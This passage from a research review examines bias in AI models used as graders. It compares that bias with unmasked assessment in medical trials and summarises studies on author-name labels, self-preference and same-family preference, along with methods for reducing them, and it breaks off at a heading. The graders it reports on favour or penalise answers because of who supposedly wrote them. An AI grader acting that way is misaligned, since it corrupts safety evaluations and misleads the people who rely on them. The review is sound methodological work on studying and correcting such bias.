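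The widest gap is between the ROR of 0.64 in the 2012 same-patient review and MetaBLIND's 1.01. Both estimates are imprecise, and their intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96. If the two studies are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. Replacing 0.64 with Pitre and colleagues' same-patient estimate of 0.86 raises that probability to about 6%. Wide intervals therefore explain much of the apparent conflict, but probably not all of it.

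Confounding by trial quality is a poor explanation for MetaBLIND's result. Trials with masked assessors tend to be better run in other ways, and in MetaBLIND their odds of adequate allocation concealment were three times as high. Poor methods usually inflate treatment effects, so this confounding should make the bias from unmasked assessment look larger than it is, and may have contributed to the exaggeration in BRANDO and ROBES. Confounding could hide a real bias only if it worked in the opposite direction. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest this could happen if pragmatic trials, which accept a broad range of patients and do little to control whether they follow the treatment, use masking less often and also find smaller benefits. MetaBLIND did not adjust for this.

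Poor reporting could also dilute a real difference by putting trials in the wrong group. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) documented poor reporting even in four leading medical journals. MetaBLIND counted the 6% of trials with unclear masking as unmasked, along with trials whose reports never mentioned masking or a placebo.

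However, the errors would have to be very common to explain the gap. If a share *e* of the trials in each group belongs in the other, the logarithm of the ROR is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. About a third of the trials in each group would have to be mislabeled to turn a true ROR of 0.64 into 0.86, the lower end of MetaBLIND's interval. That much misreading is unlikely, because when different teams in BRANDO had classified the same trials, they usually agreed about double masking (median kappa 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two teams can still agree about a report that is itself wrong, though. Assessors who worked out the treatment despite the masking would also reduce the difference.

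Biases in opposite directions may also cancel out. The doctors in the retinitis trials, for example, apparently favoured the established infusion over the new oral drug. BRANDO's unadjusted estimates for subjective outcomes were an ROR of 0.78, a κ of 0.37 and a φ of 0.23. Taken at face value, they imply that 95% of unmasked trials would have RORs between about 0.33 and 1.8, and that more than a quarter would be biased against the new treatment. Savović and colleagues also found extra variation among unmasked trials with subjective outcomes in ROBES, and concluded that the direction and size of the bias in such trials are unpredictable.

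That evidence is limited because the model assumes that unmasked trials vary at least as much as masked ones, so it can't detect whether they vary less. When Moustgaard and colleagues reanalysed their data without this assumption, unmasked trials appeared to vary less, if anything, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. Cancellation is plausible, and some individual trials directly support it, but nobody has shown that it produced MetaBLIND's average.

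The samples also differ in ways that would widen the gap. Investigators have most reason to pay for a second set of assessors when they expect judgement to affect the result. The 2012 and 2013 same-patient reviews included no fully objective outcomes, whereas 15 of the 46 meta-analyses behind MetaBLIND's estimate for assessors used outcomes that left little room for judgement. Same-patient comparisons in cancer trials, where standard criteria guide the reading of scans, found little or no exaggeration, and Funada and colleagues caution that the larger figures from other fields may not apply to cancer trials.

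MetaBLIND has its own selection problem, because it could use only meta-analyses that contained both masked and unmasked trials. This excludes fields where every trial is masked because researchers consider masking essential. But MetaBLIND found no exaggeration for highly subjective outcomes either, though from only eight meta-analyses, so the choice of outcomes can't be the whole explanation.

The data best fit a bias that is substantial in some settings and small or absent in others. Imprecise estimates make the results of same-patient and between-trial comparisons look further apart than they are. Same-patient comparisons remain the better evidence that knowing the treatment can change an assessor's judgment. Between-trial comparisons cover far more of medicine and suggest that the average exaggeration is well below 36% and may be close to zero.

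### From medical assessors to AI graders

An evaluator can't correct an AI safety result by subtracting 36%, or the 13% from ROBES. Each figure is an average over a particular mix of outcomes and assessors, and a given grader's bias may even run in the opposite direction. The medical averages also cover many assessors, whose biases partly cancel. A safety evaluation may use one model to grade every response, so any bias in that model will affect the whole comparison.

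The bias in percentage points for a given ROR also depends on how often a masked grader would mark responses unsafe. With an ROR of 0.64, an intervention that does nothing would appear to reduce unsafe responses by about 6 percentage points if that rate is 20%, but by only 0.7 points if it is 2%.

Researchers have little need to borrow a figure from medicine, because an AI grader can score the same response in separate sessions with and without the arm label. The medical evidence is more useful for predicting the results of such experiments.

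Bias should grow with the amount of judgement a verdict requires. BRANDO and the same-patient reviews support this prediction, but ROBES and MetaBLIND don't, so it could easily fail. An evaluator could test it by having a grader apply a range of criteria with and without the label, from whether a response contains a phone number to whether it is manipulative. Showing the label should barely change the phone-number verdicts and should change the manipulation verdicts most.

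The bias should follow the grader's expectations, even when that works against the new intervention. If a grader is lenient towards responses labelled "with safety principles" because it expects them to be safe, it should be just as lenient when an experimenter puts that label on control responses. A label that leads it to expect dangerous behaviour should make it stricter. If both labels make the grader stricter, expectation alone can't explain the change.

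A few changed verdicts should be enough to alter the measured effect. In the same-patient trials, changing a median of 3% of the unmasked verdicts would have removed the bias. In the chatbot example, the ROR of 0.85 came from a net change of about 22 verdicts out of 2,000, or 1.1%. The prediction would fail if the label changed few verdicts and those changes were balanced within each arm.

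## Experiments that change only the author's name

The simplest way to test whether an author's name affects an AI grader is to send the grader the same response several times and change only the stated author. One request names no author, another names the true author, and a third names a false one. This design, the label swap, is the AI counterpart of the trials in which masked and unmasked assessors judged the same patients, but the comparison is cleaner because the same grader gives both the masked and unmasked scores.

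Suppose a grader that sees authors' names gives Claude's answers higher scores than Gemini's. Claude's answers may be better, the grader may like their style, or the name may have influenced it. To isolate the effect of the name, researchers can have the grader score the same answer under both names and compare the scores. They repeat this over many texts, and several times for each text, because a grader's scores vary even between identical requests.

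False labels help separate the effect of an author's name from the effect of the grader recognising the author's prose. If every name is true, "Claude" always appears above Claude's own prose, and a change in score could come from the name itself or from the grader recognising the prose after seeing the name. Experiments that only hide or show true names still measure the effect of unmasking in practice, but they can't separate these two causes.

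### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, character, setting or style. They asked each model to pick the 20 most useful for a single story, and repeated this 30 times per model. Because all the models chose from the same sentences, no selection contained a model's own phrasing. A simple classifier still identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

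The same ten models then graded selections on a scale of 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, tellability (whether the story would have a point) and dimensionality (whether its elements depend on one another). The first round did not name the author, and the graders showed no overall preference for their own work after the analysis controlled for quality and each grader's strictness.

For the labelled round, Chae and colleagues used those scores to build 40 pairs per grader, each with one selection by the grader and one by another model. The grader had scored the two within 0.25 points of each other overall and within one point on every dimension. The researchers then showed the grader each selection under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". This gave four conditions per pair, or 4,800 runs across ten graders with three repetitions.

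| Who made the selection | Labelled as the grader's own | Labelled as another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 4.92 | 4.50 | 0.42 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | 0.43 |

The label changed the average score by 0.43 points, while the real author made almost no difference. The effect was the same size whether the label was true or false, so the graders were responding to the label in the request and not to anything they recognised in the selection. The effect was largest for dimensionality (0.57 points, about a third of the standard deviation of those scores) and smallest for coherence (0.29 points).

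Compared with unlabelled scores, the label "your own selection" raised scores by about 0.15 points on average across the ten graders, and "another language model" lowered them by about 0.28, so the lowered scores account for roughly two thirds of the gap between the two labels. Six graders showed both effects. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labelled as their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's, and Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under either label. All ten gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "another" label, by between 0.19 and 0.65 points.

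This split is less certain than the total. The unlabelled scores came from an earlier round, and the researchers had used them to choose the pairs, so chance highs and lows in that round could have shifted the baseline. The 0.43 comes from comparing the two labels directly, so it doesn't depend on that baseline.

A smaller experiment with research proposals suggests that labeling a proposal as the grader's own can raise or lower its scores, depending on the criterion. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and a model outside the group rewrote them all in a uniform style. On scales from 1 to 10, the label raised overall scores by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. It had no clear effect on expected effectiveness.

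### Real model names

Chae and colleagues kept model names out of their labels because a name also carries a reputation. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) used real model names in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. All three models then voted for the best post under each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They did this with no author names, with the true names, and with two different arrangements of false names.

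False author names changed the graders' votes by up to 50 percentage points. The table shows how often each grader voted for posts it had written.

| Grader | No names | True names | With a false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 45% | 26% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 11% | 51% as "Claude" |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 60% | 18% as "Gemini" |

Self-preference can't explain the middle row. A grader that favours itself should vote for its own posts more often when it sees its own name on them, but Gemini almost stopped voting for its posts under its own name and went back to voting for them when they carried a competitor's name. A better explanation is that all three graders associate the names with the same reputations. They may have learned from their training data that people rate Claude highly and Gemini less so, although the experiment didn't test where these associations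 came from.

Claude's rise from 47% to 60% fits either explanation. One way to separate them is to check whether Claude favors its own name more than other graders do. True names raised Claude's votes for its own posts by 13 points and ChatGPT's votes for Claude's posts by 11. The difference of about 2 points could be self-preference, but with ten titles it is very weak evidence.

The names did not entirely override the text. When one false labeling scheme put the name "ChatGPT" on Claude's posts and "Claude" on Gemini's, Claude still gave 54% of its votes to its own posts. Saraf and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the "Claude" label raised scores regardless of who wrote the post.

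The shifts in ratings were much smaller, at most 12 points on a scale converted to percentages. Votes exaggerate a label's influence because a grader must pick one winner. When two posts are nearly equal, a slight bias decides the vote, and a false-name scheme changes the labels on all the competing posts at once. So a 50-point label effect in votes does not represent four times as much bias as a 12-point effect in ratings.

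Newer graders show smaller average effects. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four texts from 0 to 10. He wrote the texts himself so that no grader could recognise its own prose. He changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude" or "Document_from_Sergey", and collected 10,944 scores. The GPT grader scored texts an average of 0.09 points lower when the filename named an AI model than when it was neutral or named a human. The Gemini grader scored them 0.20 points lower, and the Claude grader 0.12 points higher. Only the Gemini grader scored texts higher under its own family's name than under its rivals' names, by 0.05 points.

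Those averages combine larger shifts in opposite directions. The Claude grader scored a book extract 0.56 points lower under its own family's name than under a rival's, and an article about chess 0.49 lower, but it scored an exam answer 0.75 higher. Popov's many repetitions make these figures precise for the four texts, but four texts are too few to show the average effect across other texts, however often a model grades them.

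The effect of the name also depended on how the text reached the grader. When Popov put the exam answer and its filename in the prompt, the Claude grader scored it 0.69 points higher with the name "Claude" than with no name. When another Claude model passed on the same text, the difference disappeared. When the grader opened an uploaded file, the name lowered the score by 0.28 points. Popov tested only one text and one grader, but the results are a reason to measure label effects in the same software that will run the evaluation.

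Two studies compared grading with names hidden to grading with true names shown, and found modest changes in opposite directions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank eight answers to each of 200 questions from doctors. With names hidden, graders placed their own answers 1.24 positions higher than other graders placed the same answers. With names shown, the gap fell to 1.15 (95% interval for the change, −0.15 to −0.04).

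In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, a study from the payments company Visa, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models grade explanations of how risky different kinds of merchant are. Some graders overrated their own work and others underrated it. Hiding the names shrank these biases by an average of 26% without reversing any of them. The study replaced the names with "Expert 1" to "Expert 5", and because "expert" is a flattering word, this was not quite the same as using no label. In both studies, most of the bias was present without names.

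### Factual and political questions

The medical evidence led to a prediction that bias should grow with the amount of judgement a verdict requires. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, appear to confirm this for bias caused by seeing the author's name. Seven models graded answers by three models to 58 questions, half factual and half about politics or preferences. No model graded its own answers. Each grader scored the answers first without names and then with the true names. Pardasani and Singh report that the names had little effect on scores for factual questions and shifted scores more for political ones. They use the result to argue for a system in which graders commit to a score before they learn who wrote the answer.

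The largest shifts come from very small groups. On questions about the international contest over computer chips, the grader GLM 5.1 scored answers by Sarvam M, an Indian model, 7.0 points higher after seeing the name (P = 0.025), and Qwen3 scored them 5.2 points higher (P = 0.043). Across all 29 political and preference questions, GLM's shift for Sarvam M was 2.7 points, which was not significant, and Qwen3's was −0.6. The strongest political result, a 1.6-point rise when Llama 3.3 graded answers by OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS (P = 0.003), is based on nine answers.

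Pardasani and Singh also ran many tests without correcting for how many they ran. Their main results contain 36 comparisons, one for each pairing of grader and author in each half of the question set. Three have P-values below 0.05. If names had no effect and the tests were independent, three or more P-values that low would occur about 27% of the time. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require P below 0.0014, and the smallest of the 36 is 0.0042. The tests on narrower groups of questions further increase the chance of false positives.

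The 36 comparisons also don't clearly separate the two kinds of question. One of the three low P-values is for factual questions and two are for the others. The median shift, ignoring direction, was about 0.7 points for factual questions and 1.0 for the rest, which weakly supports the prediction. The direction of individual shifts is uncertain because the study's formula subtracts the named score from the anonymous one, but in its text a positive result means a higher score after naming.

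### "Human", "expert" and other sources

Better evidence that judgement matters comes from labels that give a type of author instead of a name. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, six graders chose the better response in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. The researchers then swapped the labels within each pair and measured how much more often a grader picked a response under one label than under the other.

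GPT-4o favoured the label "human" over "LLM" by 6 points for factual answers and 16 for stories. People had written all the factual answers, so the "LLM" label on them was always false. For stories, the shift ranged from 7 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 with Gemma 3. For factual answers, GPT-4o also favoured "human" over "unknown" by 7 points, and the margin rose to 18 when the label was "human expert in the field".

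The graders had to give a reason for each choice, but at most 2% of the reasons mentioned the source label. An evaluator who looks for bias by reading these explanations would miss nearly all of the label's influence. Mentioning a label didn't remove its influence either. When the labels gave dates instead of authors, Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons on factual questions and still favoured the newer label by 32 points. The six graders are old by now, and newer ones may explain their choices differently.

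Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, compared AI graders with people. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Thirteen models and 556 people then chose the passage that better matched a given style.

| Graders | GPT-4's passage chosen, no labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Shift |
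|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |

The shift, which is the difference between reversed and true labels, was two and a half times as large for the models. Queneau's fame doesn't explain it, because the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced a similar bias in the models. Most safety comparisons are between AI systems, so a general prejudice against AI writing would affect both arms. That prejudice would matter in a study that compares a model's responses with answers written by people.

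### Separating names from answer order

When a grader sees several answers together, their order can affect the scores too. An experiment that hides the names and shuffles the answers at the same time can't tell which change made the difference. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, kept the two apart. Twelve models answered 420 questions and graded one another's answers from 1 to 10 under three conditions:

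| Condition | Names | Order of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Hidden | Shuffled |
| Tests names | Shown | Shuffled |
| Tests order | Hidden | Fixed |

Each test condition differs from the reference in one way. Showing names raised some models' scores and lowered others', which again fits an effect of reputation better than a uniform effect of naming. Fixing the order raised the score of whichever model came first by 0.39 points. If the researchers had compared named answers in a fixed order with unnamed answers in a shuffled order, the apparent effect of naming that model would have included those 0.39 points.

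Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of 0.39 for order may partly reflect how graders respond to one model's answers, because that model always came first in the fixed condition. The estimates for names may be lower than they would be in a typical evaluation, because graders had instructions to ignore writing style and not to try to identify authors.

### How far these tasks are from safety grading

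All these graders judged the quality of stories, blog posts, medical answers or explanations of business risk. No published experiment appears to have kept a set of responses fixed, swapped the model names on them and recorded how many the grader marked unsafe. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of attempts to break models' safeguards over several turns, had three models grade their own and each other's responses. It treats bias in models' safety grades for their own responses as an open question, and its 15 conversations were too few to answer it.

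Name effects could be smaller in safety grading, because a written policy leaves a grader less freedom than a request to judge originality, and factual tasks showed smaller label effects than creative ones. But irrelevant text can still change safety graders' verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), adding version numbers and committee notes to a safety policy changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

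Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, reworded a grader's instructions in 12 ways without changing the definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the grader marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Nearly all the variation came from copyright cases, where the rate moved by up to 39.6 percentage points, compared with at most 5.4 in the other categories. If changing the author's name works the same way, it will mainly affect verdicts on borderline responses.

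Neither experiment changed the author. New wording normally applies to both arms, so part of its effect cancels, but names differ between the arms whenever an evaluation compares two models.

A shift that looks small on a rating scale can change many verdicts. Suppose a grader's safety scores follow a normal distribution and the evaluator counts the lowest 20% as unsafe. If a label raised one arm's scores by 0.1 standard deviations, that arm's unsafe rate would fall to about 17%. A shift of about 0.36 standard deviations, the largest effect in the story experiment, would reduce the rate to about 12%, a bigger change than the true 5-point benefit in the chatbot example. The label could also raise the unsafe rate, as the lower feasibility scores for "own" research proposals suggest.

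## Do graders favour their own unlabelled answers?

Removing the author's name doesn't always mask the author, because a model's habits of length, layout, wording and argument remain in the answer. A grader may recognise its own habits, or it may score text like its own more highly without recognising it. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, the gap between graders' rankings of their own answers and other graders' rankings was 1.24 positions with names hidden, and barely changed when names were shown. If the gap is bias, hiding names did little to reduce it.

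High scores for a model's own answers don't prove self-preference bias, because those answers may be better. Researchers have corrected for quality in several ways, and their estimates of the bias range from almost none to large.

### Two early explanations

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng argued in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They used fine-tuning to change how well models could pick out their own summaries, and found that self-preference rose in line with self-recognition. But *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) tested a larger and more varied set of models on other tasks and found no general self-preference.

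Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity as the explanation instead. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text poorly. Graders scored low-perplexity text higher than human raters did, whether or not the graders had written it. On this account, a grader favours its own answers only because they are usually the easiest for it to predict, and it would favour another model's answers just as much if they were equally predictable.

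The two explanations have different consequences for masking. If recognition causes the bias, an evaluator only has to disguise the answers well enough that the grader can't identify its own. If familiarity causes it, the grader can still be biased when it can't identify its own answers, and the evaluator would have to make all the answers about equally predictable to the grader.

### Separating preference from quality

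*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) showed how misleading a single grader's scores can be. Graders from four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) chose between pairs of answers to 194 prompts, and no grader saw an answer it had written. The Qwen grader supported Qwen answers 16 percentage points more than other families' answers. The Yi grader supported Yi answers 0.4 points less than other families' answers.

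The Qwen and Yi graders were equally biased towards their own families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues compared different graders' support for the same family's answers, each of these two graders supported its own family 7.6 points more than the other graders did. Yi's answers were the weakest of the four, which hid its grader's bias, and Qwen's were the strongest, which made its grader look more biased than it was.

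Another correction compares the grader with a trusted reference. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had each grader choose between its own answers and another model's, and used the combined verdict of three other models as a gold standard. Their measure is:

DBG score = share of pairs in which the grader prefers its own answer − share in which the gold standard prefers that answer

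For example, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of pairs. The gold standard preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own work. Llama preferred Qwen's answers in only 50.0%, and a comparison with Llama alone would suggest that Qwen favours itself. The gold standard is itself a set of AI graders with their own preferences, and it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs.

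Poor grading can also produce a high DBG score without any self-preference. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scored 41.7 points when its opponent was Llama 3.1 70B. If the gold standard preferred the small model's answers in 8% of pairs, a grader that chose at random would prefer them in 50% and score 42 points. Chen and colleagues found that scores fell sharply in larger models, which better grading alone would produce.

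### How much is uncertainty?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test for this problem. They took questions on which the grader's own answer was wrong, or worse than a reference answer, and recorded how often it still chose its own. They then replaced its answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the reference, and asked again. Only the excess counts as self-preference:

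excess = probability of choosing its own inferior answer − probability of choosing another model's inferior answer

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the designs of four earlier studies in 37,448 comparisons. They attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to graders' uncertainty on questions that are hard for them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers with a probability of 35.5%, which was 0.3 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers. In the news-summary task that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries about 20 percentage points less often than other models' inferior summaries.

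The remaining 10.4% is an average, and some graders had much more. Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong MMLU answers with a probability of 65.4%, 23.3 points above the rate for other models' wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-72B, the gap was 19.3 points. The bias that remained after the test tended to be greater in larger models, the reverse of the trend in DBG scores. Most of the graders date from 2024, so the study can't show whether the trend continued in later models.

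Matching answers by whether they lost to the reference is a fairly coarse control, because one wrong answer can be more persuasive than another. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the grader. The results were consistent but less precise.

Chae and colleagues used a statistical model instead. In the unlabelled round of their experiment, the ten graders scored all 300 selections of story constraints three times each. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models', but nearly every other grader also rated Kimi's selections among the best. To allow for this, Chae and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model:

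score = baseline + β · (1 if the selection is the grader's own) + grader + author + selection

The grader term adjusts for how strict each grader is, the author term for how good each author's selections generally are, and the last term for repeated scores of the same selection. β therefore measures self-preference. With all ten graders, β was 0.18 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23). After Chae and colleagues dropped Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, it fell to 0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06).

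Those two graders had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores for every criterion. A grader like that can appear to favour itself if its own work is weak. Suppose it gives everything a 6, and the other graders rate its selections one point below average. The model then predicts that the grader will give its own selections a 5, so the 6 it actually gives counts as one point of self-preference.

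The interval around 0.003 is too narrow to apply to graders in general. Chae and colleagues also fitted a version of the model that kept all ten graders and let self-preference differ between them. The average effect was not significant, but the standard deviation between graders was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the criterion. With ten graders and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average is uncertain by about 0.3 points in either direction. Safety evaluations often use only one grader, and about a third of graders would differ from the average by more than half a point.

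### The medical study

Ansari and colleagues' main analysis covered 620 questions, with names hidden and the order of the eight answers shuffled. Their measure keeps the answer fixed and changes the grader:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven other graders − rank from the model that wrote the answer

A positive value means that the model that wrote an answer ranked it closer to first place than the other models did. The average was 1.22 positions (1.18 to 1.26), and all eight models favoured their own answers. The ranks in this table follow from the study's published averages.

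| Model | Average rank from the other seven graders | Average rank from itself | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

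Answer quality, as measured by the other graders' rankings, does not explain these gaps. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers first almost every time, but the other graders also placed them near the top, so its bias is less than one position. The Qwen models usually ranked their own answers near the bottom, but still placed them higher than the other graders did.

Uncertainty doesn't explain most of the gaps either. A grader that ranked answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. This could explain the Qwen models' bias, since it would raise their weak answers by about two positions. But random ranking would produce a bias of only 0.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it would lower the positions of GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5's own answers.

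Differences of opinion about what makes a good answer are harder to rule out. A model that gives higher scores to answers with detailed sourcing will probably also provide it in its own answers, and it may be right to do both. GPT-5.6 Sol scores its own answers differently from how seven other graders score them, but the physicians' review is incomplete, so it is unclear whose scores a doctor would agree with.

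### Why the studies disagree

The 89.6% and the 1.22 positions measure different things. Roytburg and colleagues started from every vote for a grader's own inferior answer, so their total includes all the mistakes that a weak grader makes on hard questions. Ansari and colleagues first subtracted the other graders' rankings, which removes much of the shared error. Discounting their result by 90% would therefore be wrong. The 20-point excesses in the larger models that Roytburg and colleagues tested are compatible with a substantial bias in the medical study.

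The material also matters, because the selections in Chae and colleagues' study contained none of their authors' own prose, while the medical answers kept all of it. If self-preference depends mainly on how an answer is written, it should appear only with the medical answers. Explicit labels changed scores in Chae and colleagues' task, so the graders could favour work they believed to be their own. However, the task is a weak test of familiarity because every sentence came from the same source and the researchers shuffled the order.

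Ranks also make small differences look large. Five of the eight medical models had average ranks between 3.4 and 4.6, so a slight preference could move an answer past several competitors. When Ansari and colleagues tested simulated consultations with patients, the bias was 0.53 to 0.62 rank positions, or 0.25 to 0.30 on standardised rubric scores.

Averages across graders can hide biases in opposite directions. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers that two separate graders had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. For each of 20 models, they took how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when it had written neither. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three scored close to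 zero. Results ranged from +31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some of those differences may not be due to self-preference. The baseline averages over both answers in a pair, so it can't remove the advantage of a style that every grader likes. If most graders found LongCat's answers more appealing than their scores suggest, LongCat would appear to favour itself. The medical study avoids this by comparing different graders on the same answer. Seven of the 20 models also identified the clearly better of two answers less than 80% of the time.

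Together, the studies suggest that the bias is real but uneven, and that it depends mostly on the text. Differences in answer quality and poor grading explain much of the self-preference reported in early studies, but they can't explain the largest gaps in current models.

### Preference for the grader's own family

Using a different model from the same company may not solve the problem. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, graders supported their own family's answers by an average of 6.7 points more than other graders did (5.3 to 8.4), with differences ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Adding human verdicts to the analysis did not change the effect where the two annotators agreed, but they agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. The average may understate the preference because graders reversed their choice in 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and the analysis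 counted those pairs as ties.

This study also provides some evidence that familiarity contributes to the family effect. A grader gave each successive token (a word or part of a word) a typical probability of about 50% in its own family's answers, compared with 25% in other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference shrank the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of the effect, since shared training could make an answer both easier for the grader to predict and more appealing to it.

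Ansari and colleagues found that graders ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than graders from other families did. They say this result can't separate preference for the family from preference for the exact model, because each pair of graders included the answer's author. But if both of their averages weight all answers equally, combining them implies that a grader favoured its own answers by about 1.4 positions and its sibling's by about 1.2, relative to graders from other families.

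Graders don't always favour their own answers or those of related models. In Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues' *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude graders favoured other models from their own families, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that Gemma graders overestimated other Gemma models on a medical benchmark, while Llama graders showed no strong preference. The bias was comparatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores as a baseline and found no family effect for Llama, Qwen or Sarvam, with all three estimates within 0.04 standard deviations of zero.

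There is little direct evidence from safety grading. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, checked whether graders failed responses from their own model family less often than those from other families, and found no strong pattern. That comparison uses different responses for each family, so a grader could be lenient towards its own family and still fail it more often because its responses are less safe.

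*MHSafeEval* (2026) measured how often GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite agreed about harmful responses from AI counsellors. They agreed on 60% of responses from GPT-3.5 and 62% from Gemini 2.5. *MHSafeEval* treats this as evidence against self-preference, but if GPT-4o-mini excused GPT-3.5's failures, that would probably lower its agreement with Gemini, not raise it. Similar agreement rates can also hide errors in opposite directions, as the medical trials showed.

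### Attempts to reduce the bias

Telling graders to be fair has done little to reduce the bias. Ansari and colleagues instructed theirs not to infer who had written an answer, but the bias remained. Giving them five explicit criteria made no clear difference either, as the bias was 1.26 positions without the criteria and 1.22 with them. Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results when they asked graders to reason before giving a verdict, and self-preference rose in some Qwen models.

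Yang and colleagues had more success by making graders choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won the most categories won overall. This reduced measured bias by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased graders. LongCat's bias fell by 70%, so the average reduction for the other three was under 20%.

Rewriting the answers also reduces the bias. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, which lowered the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The remaining bias may come from content that the rewriting kept. They also fine-tuned two models on the same dataset, which cut one score from 10.5 to 2.1 points and the other from 2.1 to 1.1. Few evaluators can retrain both the grader and the model under test, and doing so would change the model they want to measure.

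In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered the grader's internal activity as it ran, a method called steering. They tested one grader, Llama 3.1 8B, on pairs of news summaries, and used three other models to decide when it was right to prefer its own summary. The table shows how many of the grader's original verdicts each method reversed.

| Method | Unjustified votes for itself (higher is better) | Justified votes for itself (lower is better) | Correct votes for the other model (lower is better) |
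|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder about self-preference | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Best three steering methods | 97% | 47% to 93% | 20% to 50% |

One method reversed 97% of the grader's unjustified votes for itself, but it also reversed 93% of the justified ones, so it mostly taught the grader to vote against its own answers. Fine-tuning corrected only half of the unjustified votes but reversed far fewer of the justified ones, so it is more useful to an evaluator who needs accurate grades.

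### When self-preference biases a safety effect

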